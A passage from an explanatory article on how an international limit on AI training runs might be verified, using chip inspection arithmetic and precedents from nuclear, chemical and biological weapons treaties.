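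Random checks can be efficient once inspectors know where the chips are. Suppose 3% of a country's declared chips are secretly working on a banned training run, and an inspection reliably shows what a chip is doing. An inspector who checks *n* chips at random misses the violation with probability 0.97^*n*. With 100 checks, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching it.

The same method is useless for undeclared chips. If China received the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May, and inspectors lost track of one in 25, the missing 35,000 could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in about three months.

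Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could not tell what a researcher knows, or how many copies of a model's weights exist. Even if they could see the machines, they may mistake training for ordinary use, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers. Within a few years, inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest conventional training runs if both governments opened their data centres. A ban on automated AI research would be far harder to check.

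People inside a company can fill some of these gaps. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the gates without needing to see the designs. Amodei's embedded evaluators would need much more access. A company might give that access to an independent American organisation but would be very unlikely to give it to Chinese officials.

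### Why some treaties could detect cheating

Nuclear safeguards rely on materials that are scarce and leave traces. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. If enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb goes missing, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. In 1992, samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

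Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were weakest at undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected one until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors gained wider access. Detection also didn't guarantee compliance, since North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty set no numerical limit on the arsenals of the United States or China, so it is a poor model for rivals that want identical limits.

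The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for private industry. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must declare it, and international inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites. A company can cover equipment or restrict access to protect its trade secrets, as long as it shows in some other way that it is not making weapons. In the United States, inspectors may need a search warrant if an owner refuses entry. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 but barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for testing.

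These inspections are better at detecting factories than small secret stocks. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The next year, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but have been reluctant to do so.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of staff, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted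 to the programme in 1992.

Inspections might not have been enough to enforce the ban on biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Copied model weights are similarly hard to detect, though large groups of chips are easier to find. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for biological weapons inspections, arguing that they would expose companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI developers would probably make the same objection. To answer it, a treaty on training runs would need to protect trade secrets as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.
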